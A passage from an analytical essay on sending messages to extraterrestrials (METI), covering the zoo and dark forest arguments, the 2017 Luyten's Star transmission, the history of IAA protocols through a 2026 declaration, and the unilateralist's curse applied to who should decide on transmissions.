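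In a letter quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Freelancing an Interstellar Message* (2016), Vakoch proposes that publicly funded observatories judge METI projects by ordinary peer review, in competition with other proposals for telescope time. Referees would presumably ask how the applicants plan to receive any reply.

### Are they waiting for a call?

Vakoch's main reason for hoping for an answer is the zoo hypothesis, proposed by John Ball in 1973, that other civilizations know about us and could reach us but choose to leave us alone, perhaps until we reach some level of maturity. Some scientists take it very seriously. Centauri Dreams' *Can the ‘Zoo Hypothesis’ Be Saved?* (2024) discusses a *Nature Astronomy* paper by Crawford and Schulze-Makuch on whether the apparent absence of technological civilizations is down to, in the words of its title, "the zoo hypothesis or nothing".

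Vakoch asks us to imagine visitors at London Zoo who are about to leave the zebras when one zebra looks them in the eye and taps out prime numbers with its hoof. The visitors would now stay, although they already knew the zebra was there. He thinks a message could similarly change how extraterrestrials who are watching us treat us, even if they already know we exist.

Gertz calls the hypothesis "perfectly plausible", but points out that other civilizations may be silent because they know of a danger that we don't. Another common objection, given in Mind Matters (2021), is that the hypothesis requires every civilization to stay silent, since a single one speaking out would break the silence.

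The zebra analogy is also a poor argument for powerful transmitters, because zoo visitors stand close to the animals. Watchers close enough to study us in detail would know that people have been asking for contact since 1974, and a weak signal would be enough to ask again without alerting anyone farther away. A strong beam is necessary only if the watchers live around another star and can't follow what we do, and the zoo analogy doesn't fit such watchers well.

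Vakoch also has an argument that does not depend on the zoo hypothesis. Because each exchange takes years, he wants the first message to be one that its recipients can understand, and an older civilization should be better at deciphering our message than we would be at deciphering theirs. In Cato Unbound's *Trust Me, I Know Exactly What’s Out There!* (2014), Brin said this might be the first cogent argument for METI, though he thought it failed. The argument does give us a reason to write in our own way and let the recipients work out the meaning, but we could do that just as well in a reply, after SETI had detected another civilization.

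### What waiting costs

"The stars are not going anywhere on human timescales," Gertz writes. If the advocates of transmitting have a just cause, they can win people over, as the campaigners for women's suffrage did, but nobody can call back a signal once it is sent. Shostak, in *Earth Calling the Cosmos*, repeats his warning that silence would burden our descendants, but that burden would come from never transmitting, and waiting only a few decades would avoid nearly all of it.

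Mounk compared METI to eating an unknown berry in a forest, which makes sense if you are starving but is foolish if you have enough food. He argued that most people have lives worth living, so humanity should not gamble them on the chance of something better. Vakoch doubts that humanity is doing so well. When he surveyed people around the world about what they would say to another civilization, one of the strongest responses was "Please help." A civilization that has lasted for thousands or millions of years might know how to survive environmental and social crises like ours.

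How much we lose by waiting depends on how badly off we are and how likely METI is to bring help in time. Even a prompt answer from the star that METI International chose would take 25 years, and Vakoch thinks the chance of getting one is poor. Waiting a decade would delay any help by a decade, which is a real loss, but a small one when weighted by the chance that help would come at all.

He also suspects that cognitive biases make people fear METI. *How Stephen Hawking Got It Wrong*, his 2024 conference abstract, names three: omission bias (the feeling that acting is riskier than doing nothing), loss aversion, and a tendency to judge danger by examples that come easily to mind, such as films about alien invasions. His example of omission bias is refusing a COVID vaccine. But researchers had tested the vaccines on thousands of people, so anyone could compare the risks of taking and refusing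 one. No comparable data exist for METI, so the biases may explain the fear, but they can't show that it is excessive.

Centauri Dreams' *METI* (2017) suggests that while we wait, we use large telescopes to look for signs of life in the atmospheres of nearby planets, and later send tiny probes at a fifth of the speed of light. A probe would take 62 years to reach the planet that METI International chose, and its report would take another 12 to get back. We might then know whether there was anyone there to contact.

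### The dark forest

Werthimer told *New Scientist* that sending messages now was like making a noise in a forest without first checking for dangerous animals (reprinted in Cowing, 2017, *SETI vs METI Dispute*). The Chinese novelist Liu Cixin had already imagined a more dangerous forest in *The Dark Forest* (2008), in which a character begins with the axioms that survival is every civilization's first need and that civilizations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same.

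Two more premises make these a reason to kill. First, no civilization can be sure that another is peaceful, or that the other considers it peaceful, and messages take too long to settle the question. Second, technology can advance so suddenly that a harmless neighbour becomes deadly before anyone can react. The safest course is therefore to hide and to destroy any civilization you notice. One reader commented on Centauri Dreams' 2016 article that the novel had turned them from a supporter of contact into a firm opponent.

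Game theorists call this kind of situation a Hobbesian trap. Two parties who would both prefer peace may still fight, because each fears that the other will strike first. But fear alone doesn't make striking the better choice. Suppose a hidden civilization notices a neighbour. When the probabilities are small, a first strike improves its chances only if, roughly,

s × q > e + c/L

where q is the chance that the neighbour would otherwise destroy it, s the chance that the strike removes the threat, e the chance that striking gets the attacker itself destroyed, c the cost of the weapon, and L the value the attacker places on its own survival. If survival matters more than anything else, L is enormous and the cost of the weapon hardly counts. The risk of exposure still counts in full, because it threatens survival too. If the neighbour has a 1% chance of turning deadly and the strike is 90% reliable,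 even a free weapon is worth using only if the chance of fatal exposure is below 0.9%.

It is hard to see how an attacker could be so sure. Gertz imagines a bullet-sized projectile carrying a self-replicating pathogen, but the attacker would have to know a lot about the victim's biology to design the pathogen. An attacker could use a fast, heavy projectile without that knowledge, but would have to accelerate it. If the attacker used the kind of microwave beam that Billingham and Benford expect humans to build one day, the launch would be thousands of times brighter than Arecibo's radar, and the beam would point roughly at the victim and whatever lies behind it. A civilization that launched from an empty system might avoid revealing its home, but it could not know whether anyone else had detected the launch.

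Sudden technical growth also makes a strike less reliable. A message takes 50 years to reach an attacker 50 light years away, and a weapon travelling at a tenth of the speed of light takes another 500 years to reach the sender. If a civilization can change beyond recognition in a century, the sender may have defences, colonies on other worlds or weapons of its own by then.

A careful hunter should therefore strike before its victims develop technology, when they can't evade the attack or retaliate. Vakoch's argument about the atmosphere is strongest here. Oxygen has been a visible sign of life on Earth for about two billion years, long enough for light to have crossed the Galaxy many times. He concludes that any paranoid aliens have had "plenty of time to come to Earth". Our existence is good evidence against a nearby civilization that can destroy living planets easily and safely and chooses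 to do so.

Mounk points out that thousands of planets may have simple life, so an attacker might save its effort for those that develop radio. This is possible, but only for a narrow range of attackers who find a strike too difficult or risky to use on a planet of microbes, yet easy and safe enough to use on a civilization they know almost nothing about.

We can infer much less about hunters of this sort from our survival since the invention of radio. A weapon sent in response to signals from 1930 and moving at half the speed of light could have hit us by now only if it came from within 32 light years. At a tenth of the speed of light, the limit is nine. Earth's oxygen may even make a message more dangerous if such hunters exist, because it gives them a reason to keep watching for the first sign of technology.

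The dark forest is therefore a weak explanation for the silence of the whole Galaxy. It needs much weaker assumptions to work as a warning about METI, because one frightened neighbour with a good weapon would be enough to make transmitting dangerous.

### The message to Luyten's Star

METI International sent its first message on 16, 17 and 18 October 2017, using a radar near Tromsø in Norway that normally studies the upper atmosphere. The target was Luyten's Star, a red dwarf 12.4 light years away, which the message will reach in the spring of 2030. Scientific American's *New Keys to Help Extraterrestrials Unlock Our Messages* explains that the star's planet GJ 273b was the nearest known potentially habitable world in view of the transmitter. The message combined short pieces of music from the Sónar festival in Barcelona with a tutorial in mathematics and science. Vakoch says they designed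 it for recipients who might be blind, so instead of drawing pictures it uses pulses of different lengths and frequencies to convey time and frequency.

The public learned of the transmission about a month after it was sent, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In Attempt to Contact Intelligent Life, Group Sends Musical Signal*. A critic at Centauri Dreams objected that a group acting in secret represents only itself, even if it claims to speak for Earth.

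Benford argued, in a piece also published by Centauri Dreams, that nobody would hear the message. The transmitter had two megawatts of power, but its dish was only 32 metres wide, so its effective power was about a hundredth of Arecibo's and a tenth of that used for Zaitsev's messages. It was about a quarter of what NASA uses for a routine command to a distant spacecraft. Benford concluded that nobody with telescopes like ours could read the message, and that even detecting its energy would require a larger telescope than any we have.

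He is right that the message would be hard to read. By his figures, a dish like the 100-metre one at Green Bank, placed at Luyten's Star, would receive a signal about a fifth as strong as the noise in a channel wide enough for the message's 125 bits per second. Making out the individual bits would take at least 50 times the collecting area. But he seems too pessimistic about detecting the signal. Averaging over time reduces the noise but not the signal, so if the energy stayed in a channel that narrow, the same dish could detect it within one 33-minute transmission. The listeners would have to be pointing the dish at the Sun during one of three sessions and searching the right frequencies.

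Benford adds that nobody consulted David Messerschmitt, an engineer on METI International's advisory council, about the message. The team had sent it by switching the signal on and off, as in telegraphy, and Messerschmitt thought modern coding could have carried the information considerably farther for the same energy.

Benford's calculation suggests that this message is harmless. He bases his case for a moratorium on what might follow if advocates get access to a more powerful transmitter, which they have not done so far. Wall (2017) reported that the same team planned a longer tutorial for April 2018, again from Tromsø. Other transmissions have been ceremonial, like the Beatles song that NASA beamed towards Polaris in 2008. In June 2018 the European Space Agency transmitted a recording of Hawking's voice, set to music, towards a black hole about 3,500 light years away. In May 2025 it sent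 *The Blue Danube* towards Voyager 1.

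## Who may decide to transmit? From the first protocols to 2026

These senders needed permission only from the owner of a transmitter. In 2022 Wright and colleagues knew of no significant restriction on METI apart from a lack of government money, and *The Search for Technosignatures* reports that no policy guides or limits it still. The only rules are voluntary ones that SETI researchers have written for themselves, mostly about what to do after a signal arrives.

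### The first rules, and a draft no government would sponsor

The International Academy of Astronautics, a non-governmental body that promotes cooperation in space, adopted the first protocols in its *Declaration of Principles Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1989). Discoverers agree to check their evidence, let other observatories confirm it, and then tell the public and the United Nations. Under principle 8, nobody should respond before "appropriate international consultations", but the Academy left the consultation procedure to a later agreement. Michael Michaud, the American diplomat who led the drafting, stressed in *Policy Issues on Communication with ETI* (1998) that individuals, not governments, had signed up to the declaration and that it had no legal force. All but one of the significant American searches had accepted it.

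The Academy's SETI committee went much further in its *Draft Declaration of Principles Concerning Sending Communications with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1995). It proposed that a United Nations committee on outer space should hold consultations open to every interested state, and that the General Assembly should then consider deciding whether to send a message and what to put in it. No state should transmit until those consultations had taken place. The draft's wording covers first messages as well as replies, although *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) describes it as dealing with replies. The draft addresses only states, so a private group with its own transmitter could have ignored it, but in 1997 Michaud could still say that few people had access to one powerful enough.

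The Academy's president sent the draft to foreign ministers in 1996 and asked them to consider raising it at the United Nations. Some governments were interested, but according to Michaud, each apparently wanted another to act first. The Academy presented the draft to the outer space committee in 2000, but it remained a draft.

### The quarrel over the second protocol

By 2005 many members of the Academy's committee had turned against the clause on consultation before a first message. Shostak, who chaired the committee, gives their reasons in the *IAA Study Group Status Report* of September 2006. They thought the clause was unenforceable. They also thought it was undesirable, because SETI researchers would have to dissuade the rest of the world from something "thoroughly legal". After a year of debate and a straw vote, the members at the 2005 annual meeting voted unanimously to limit the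 draft to replies.

Brin gives a different account in *Shouting At the Cosmos*. He says the draft only asked the people in charge of radio telescopes to discuss their plans in an open forum before making Earth much more visible. He writes that Shostak and a few others "abruptly balked" and allowed almost no discussion. Brin says he has never objected to METI itself, only to METI without consultation.

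The two accounts contradict each other on how much discussion there was, and both come from participants. Some later events support Brin's account. At Valencia in October 2006, the IAA SETI Permanent Committee voted to set up a subcommittee to organise an international conference on METI, but its *Subcommittees* page still listed no chair or members in April 2013. However, the Royal Society sponsored a debate in 2010 at which both sides gave papers.

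Michaud, Billingham and Brin all left SETI committees in protest, the first two almost certainly in 2007. Michaud (2013) gives that year for both in *Remembering John Billingham*, and Centauri Dreams' *Active SETI and the Public* (2007), written a few months after Michaud resigned, dates his resignation to September. Nautilus' *If ET Calls, Think Twice About Answering* (2017) instead places both resignations at Valencia.

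Shostak's first reason is weak, because the 1989 rule on replies was just as unenforceable and the committee kept it. His objection to policing lawful behaviour is better. Universe Today's *Who Speaks for Earth?* adds that he saw no clear criteria for regulating transmissions, since nobody knows what extraterrestrials can detect. But a rule could limit transmission power without settling that question, and Brin's draft called for a discussion before anyone exceeded such a limit.

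In 2010 the committee adopted a shorter version of the 1989 declaration, with the same aims and focus on radio. It still did not cover first messages. The committee's *Minutes of Meeting* (2009) list four members present at the previous year's annual meeting, including Shostak and Vakoch.

### The declaration of June 2026

The Academy's current rules are in its *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), dated 1 June. The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) announced that the update had "involved more than 350" researchers and practitioners. The drafters invited roughly that many people to comment in August 2025, and Garrett and colleagues report that 30 of them filled in the form. The SETI committee then approved the text in a vote over the winter. *A new version of the SETI protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues,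 2026) describes the approval rate among voters as very high.

The drafters had argued about how strict to be on replies. In October 2024 they tried stronger wording than the 2010 version, and in August 2025 they offered a milder alternative. The final principle 7 is firm: "Pending the outcome of such consultations, no reply should be sent." Under it, the consultations should go through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies. The procedure is left to "a separate agreement", as it was 37 years earlier.

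A footnote to that sentence states that the declaration does not address METI before a confirmed detection, which it calls a "separate and distinct subject". Sending a message before then therefore does not break these rules, regardless of the transmission's power or target star.

The footnote also opens a gap that the 1989 text arguably didn't have. The older rule covered a response to "a signal or other evidence", while the new one applies only once a detection is confirmed. If astronomers announce a promising candidate and somebody immediately beams a message at its source, the message counts as METI until the detection is confirmed. Confirmation may take a long time, as the declaration warns, and people with transmitters are likely to be most tempted to use them during that wait.

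### Must a rule on replies cover first messages?

Gertz argued in 2016 that it makes no sense to forbid replies without consultation while leaving first messages unrestricted. The Academy's own reasoning gives him a good deal of support. It said in its announcement that the decision to reply "belongs to all of humanity". If that is because the consequences could affect everyone and nobody can recall a signal, then the decision to send a first message belongs to all of humanity too.

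A reply differs from a first message, however, because it goes to somebody who certainly exists, or did when the signal left, whereas a first message will probably reach nobody. In Haqq-Misra's formula, the chance of detection might be close to one for a reply and one in a million for a message to a star chosen from a catalogue, so a reply has far more at stake and justifies a much more elaborate consultation. A detection would also give the consultation some facts, such as the distance of the senders. Thousands of people might want to answer a known civilization, while very few have tried to contact an unknown one.

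On the other hand, a first message may reveal more than a reply. Somebody who has deliberately signalled to us may already know we are here, in which case a reply would tell them only that we had heard. If METI succeeds, the first signal we detect will be an answer to a message sent without consultation, and the Academy's rule would first apply to our second message.

So Gertz is wrong if he means that consistency requires the same procedure for both. A first message so weak that only an absurdly large telescope could detect it, for example, needs no consultation. But the differences justify a lighter rule for first messages, and the Academy has no such rule.

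### The unilateralist's curse

Even if everybody with a transmitter is careful and well-meaning, letting each of them decide alone leads to too many transmissions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why. When any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone, the person who thinks most highly of it decides whether it happens. That person is also the most likely to have overestimated its value. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has often overestimated what the goods are worth.

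In their model an action has a true value V\*, which nobody knows. Each of N agents estimates it with a random error, independent of everyone else's, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors (F(x) is the probability that an error is below x), the chance p that a given agent wrongly approves a harmful action is

p = 1 − F(−V\*)

and the chance P that at least one of them does so is

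P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose that V\* is −1 and that the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An agent then makes the wrong choice only if its error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. The probability that all five agents in a group choose correctly is 0.84^5, or 42%, so the harmful action goes ahead 58% of the time. The table compares this with a majority vote and with a rule that lets any one agent block an action whose true value is +1.

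| Number of agents | Harmful action, anyone may act: goes ahead | Harmful action, majority vote: goes ahead | Beneficial action, anyone may veto: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 3% | 58% |
| 10 | 82% | 0.2% | 82% |

In the model, a group of ten agents does harm 82% of the time, even though each agent is right 84% of the time and none is reckless, selfish or biased.

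Bostrom and colleagues give examples ranging from geoengineering to the man who released rabbits in Australia in 1859. Neither these nor the examples in their earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), include METI, so applying the model to it extends their argument. In METI, the agents are the people who can approve the use of a transmitter, and only one has to agree. The message to Luyten's Star was probably too weak to do harm, but it shows that a refusal in one place may not prevent a transmission. After the SETI Institute's board turned down the Arecibo plan, Vakoch found another radar at Tromsø.

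One of the model's assumptions does not quite fit. It assumes that the action has the same value whoever takes it, but a message from Arecibo's radar would have been far easier to detect than one from Tromsø. The model should therefore count the people who control powerful transmitters, who are still few but may become more numerous. The astrobiologist David Grinspoon, whom Centauri Dreams quoted in 2007, expected that the few "mavericks" able to transmit would one day become "one in every neighborhood".

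### The principle of conformity

Their remedy, a principle of conformity, is that someone who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias. One way to achieve this is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone decides, which may be enough if people disagree because they know different things. But METI's advocates and opponents have read each other's papers for twenty years and still disagree.

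A would-be sender who can't persuade the others can still correct for being the most optimistic by asking what a message is likely to be worth given that everyone else who could have sent it chose not to. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this requires when the true values of messages vary around zero as widely as the errors in estimating them. A lone agent should act on any estimate above zero, but each of two agents should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only on an estimate above 1. If four people followed these thresholds, the harmful message with a value of −1 would be sent 9% of the time instead of 50%.

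The remaining option is to keep one's own opinion but let the group decide, or in the paper's words, "comply in action, defy in thought". The group could follow existing laws and institutions, hold a majority vote, or, if a vote is impractical, try to predict the result of one. Existing institutions are little help with METI because the 2026 declaration does not cover it. National laws would only shift the problem from individuals to countries, since the country most eager to transmit would decide for the rest.

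A vote among the owners of transmitters would be easy to organise, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who think an action is a bad idea may never acquire the means to take it, so the voters would be the optimists. They also suggest that it may be fairer to give a vote to everyone the action affects, which for METI means the whole world.

Scientists have voluntarily paused research before. In mid-1974, a few months before the Arecibo message, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause held until February 1975, when scientists at the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines for resuming. Brin cites similar pauses in biology as proof that they work. But the biologists could study the hazards in a laboratory. Nobody can run such experiments on extraterrestrials, so a pause on METI will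 probably turn into a ban unless it has an end date or a list of things to find out first.

### Objections to deferring

The calculation assumes that everyone's errors are independent, and in METI they surely aren't. Advocates and opponents have all read the same science fiction and know of only one technological civilization, our own. If everyone made exactly the same error, ten agents would be no more dangerous than one, and the chance of a harmful message would stay at 16%. Partly correlated errors weaken the curse but don't remove it. If the correlation between any two people's errors is one half, five agents send the harmful message 41% of the time and ten send it 54% of the time. A majority vote of five would reduce the 41% to about 11%, a big improvement but still far from the 3% in the table, because voting can't correct a mistake that most of the voters share.

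Bostrom and colleagues also raise the objection that lone dissenters have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most people with the same access presumably thought it wrong to do so. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies discouraged dissent so heavily that a bias towards acting alone may have done some good. This is reasonable but hard to check. A lone sender has a weaker case than Ellsberg anyway, because he gave the public information it needed to decide, whereas a sender decides before the public can. Overruling a sender who turns out to be right also only delays the transmission, provided that people can reopen the question later.

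The objection about vetoes is more serious for METI's opponents. As the last column of the table shows, letting anyone block a beneficial action does as much damage as letting anyone take a harmful one. The signatories of the 2015 statement wanted "a worldwide consensus", and the 1995 draft called for recommendations that reflected one. If consensus means that nobody objects, METI will never happen, even if it would be good for us. Nautilus suggests the United Nations Security Council as a possible mediator, but each of its five permanent members has a veto. In the model, a majority vote avoids both biases, and it is closer to what the opponents need than consensus is.

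Vakoch told Nautilus that international consultation is "nice in principle" but "almost impossible to enforce", with little chance of agreement on what to say. He is probably right about the content, but people who can't agree on a message may still agree on who should decide whether to send one. He also holds that discussion can proceed alongside transmission. It can for weak messages, each of which might even give people something definite to discuss, but discussion after a powerful message has been sent can affect only later messages.

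Haqq-Misra and colleagues agree that nobody could enforce a ban on all transmissions, and Cortellesi concludes that guidelines must therefore be lenient enough for people to follow willingly. This advice suits small dishes, whose messages hardly matter. Powerful transmitters are expensive, and in 2007 Grinspoon noted that most belonged to governments or to large organisations answerable to the public, so a rule could be strict about powerful transmitters and ignore the rest.

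Vakoch's proposal to let each observatory judge METI by ordinary peer review would not remove the unilateralist's curse, because a team turned down by one observatory's committee could apply to another's. The editor of Centauri Dreams replied that the decision should involve more than a small group reviewing one project and should cover the whole idea of METI.

### Consent

The unilateralist's curse is a reason to consult others because a group is less likely to make a mistake. Ryle made a different argument, that people should have a say in a risk they will have to bear. *The Search for Technosignatures* makes the same argument against senders who lack the consent of most humans. It adds that these senders cannot take responsibility for the result, which may come hundreds or thousands of years after they die.

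Chelsea Haramia, an American philosopher, studies what consent would require, though mainly for the time after a discovery. In Wein (2025), *Interview with Prof. Chelsea Haramia*, she argues for planning for a discovery in advance. The NRW Academy for International Affairs in Bonn, where she held a fellowship, describes her work as aiming at "informed global consent" to whatever we do next. She wants to start by finding out what the public thinks.

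Medical consent lets each patient refuse, but if every person on Earth could refuse METI, somebody certainly would. Global consent must therefore mean something weaker, such as approval by a majority or by representatives whom people accept as legitimate. *SETI and Democracy* (2020) discusses what could make a consultation on a reply legitimate. The people most likely to face the consequences of a message cannot vote because they have not been born. Nobody knows the odds, but consent can still be informed if people know that the odds are unknown and what each side thinks.

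The International Institute of Space Law set up a working group on SETI in 2024, which, according to Garrett and colleagues, deals with legal questions that might follow a detection. The Academy's next step is a permanent subcommittee of experts in ethics, law and social science. It too will advise on what to do after a detection.
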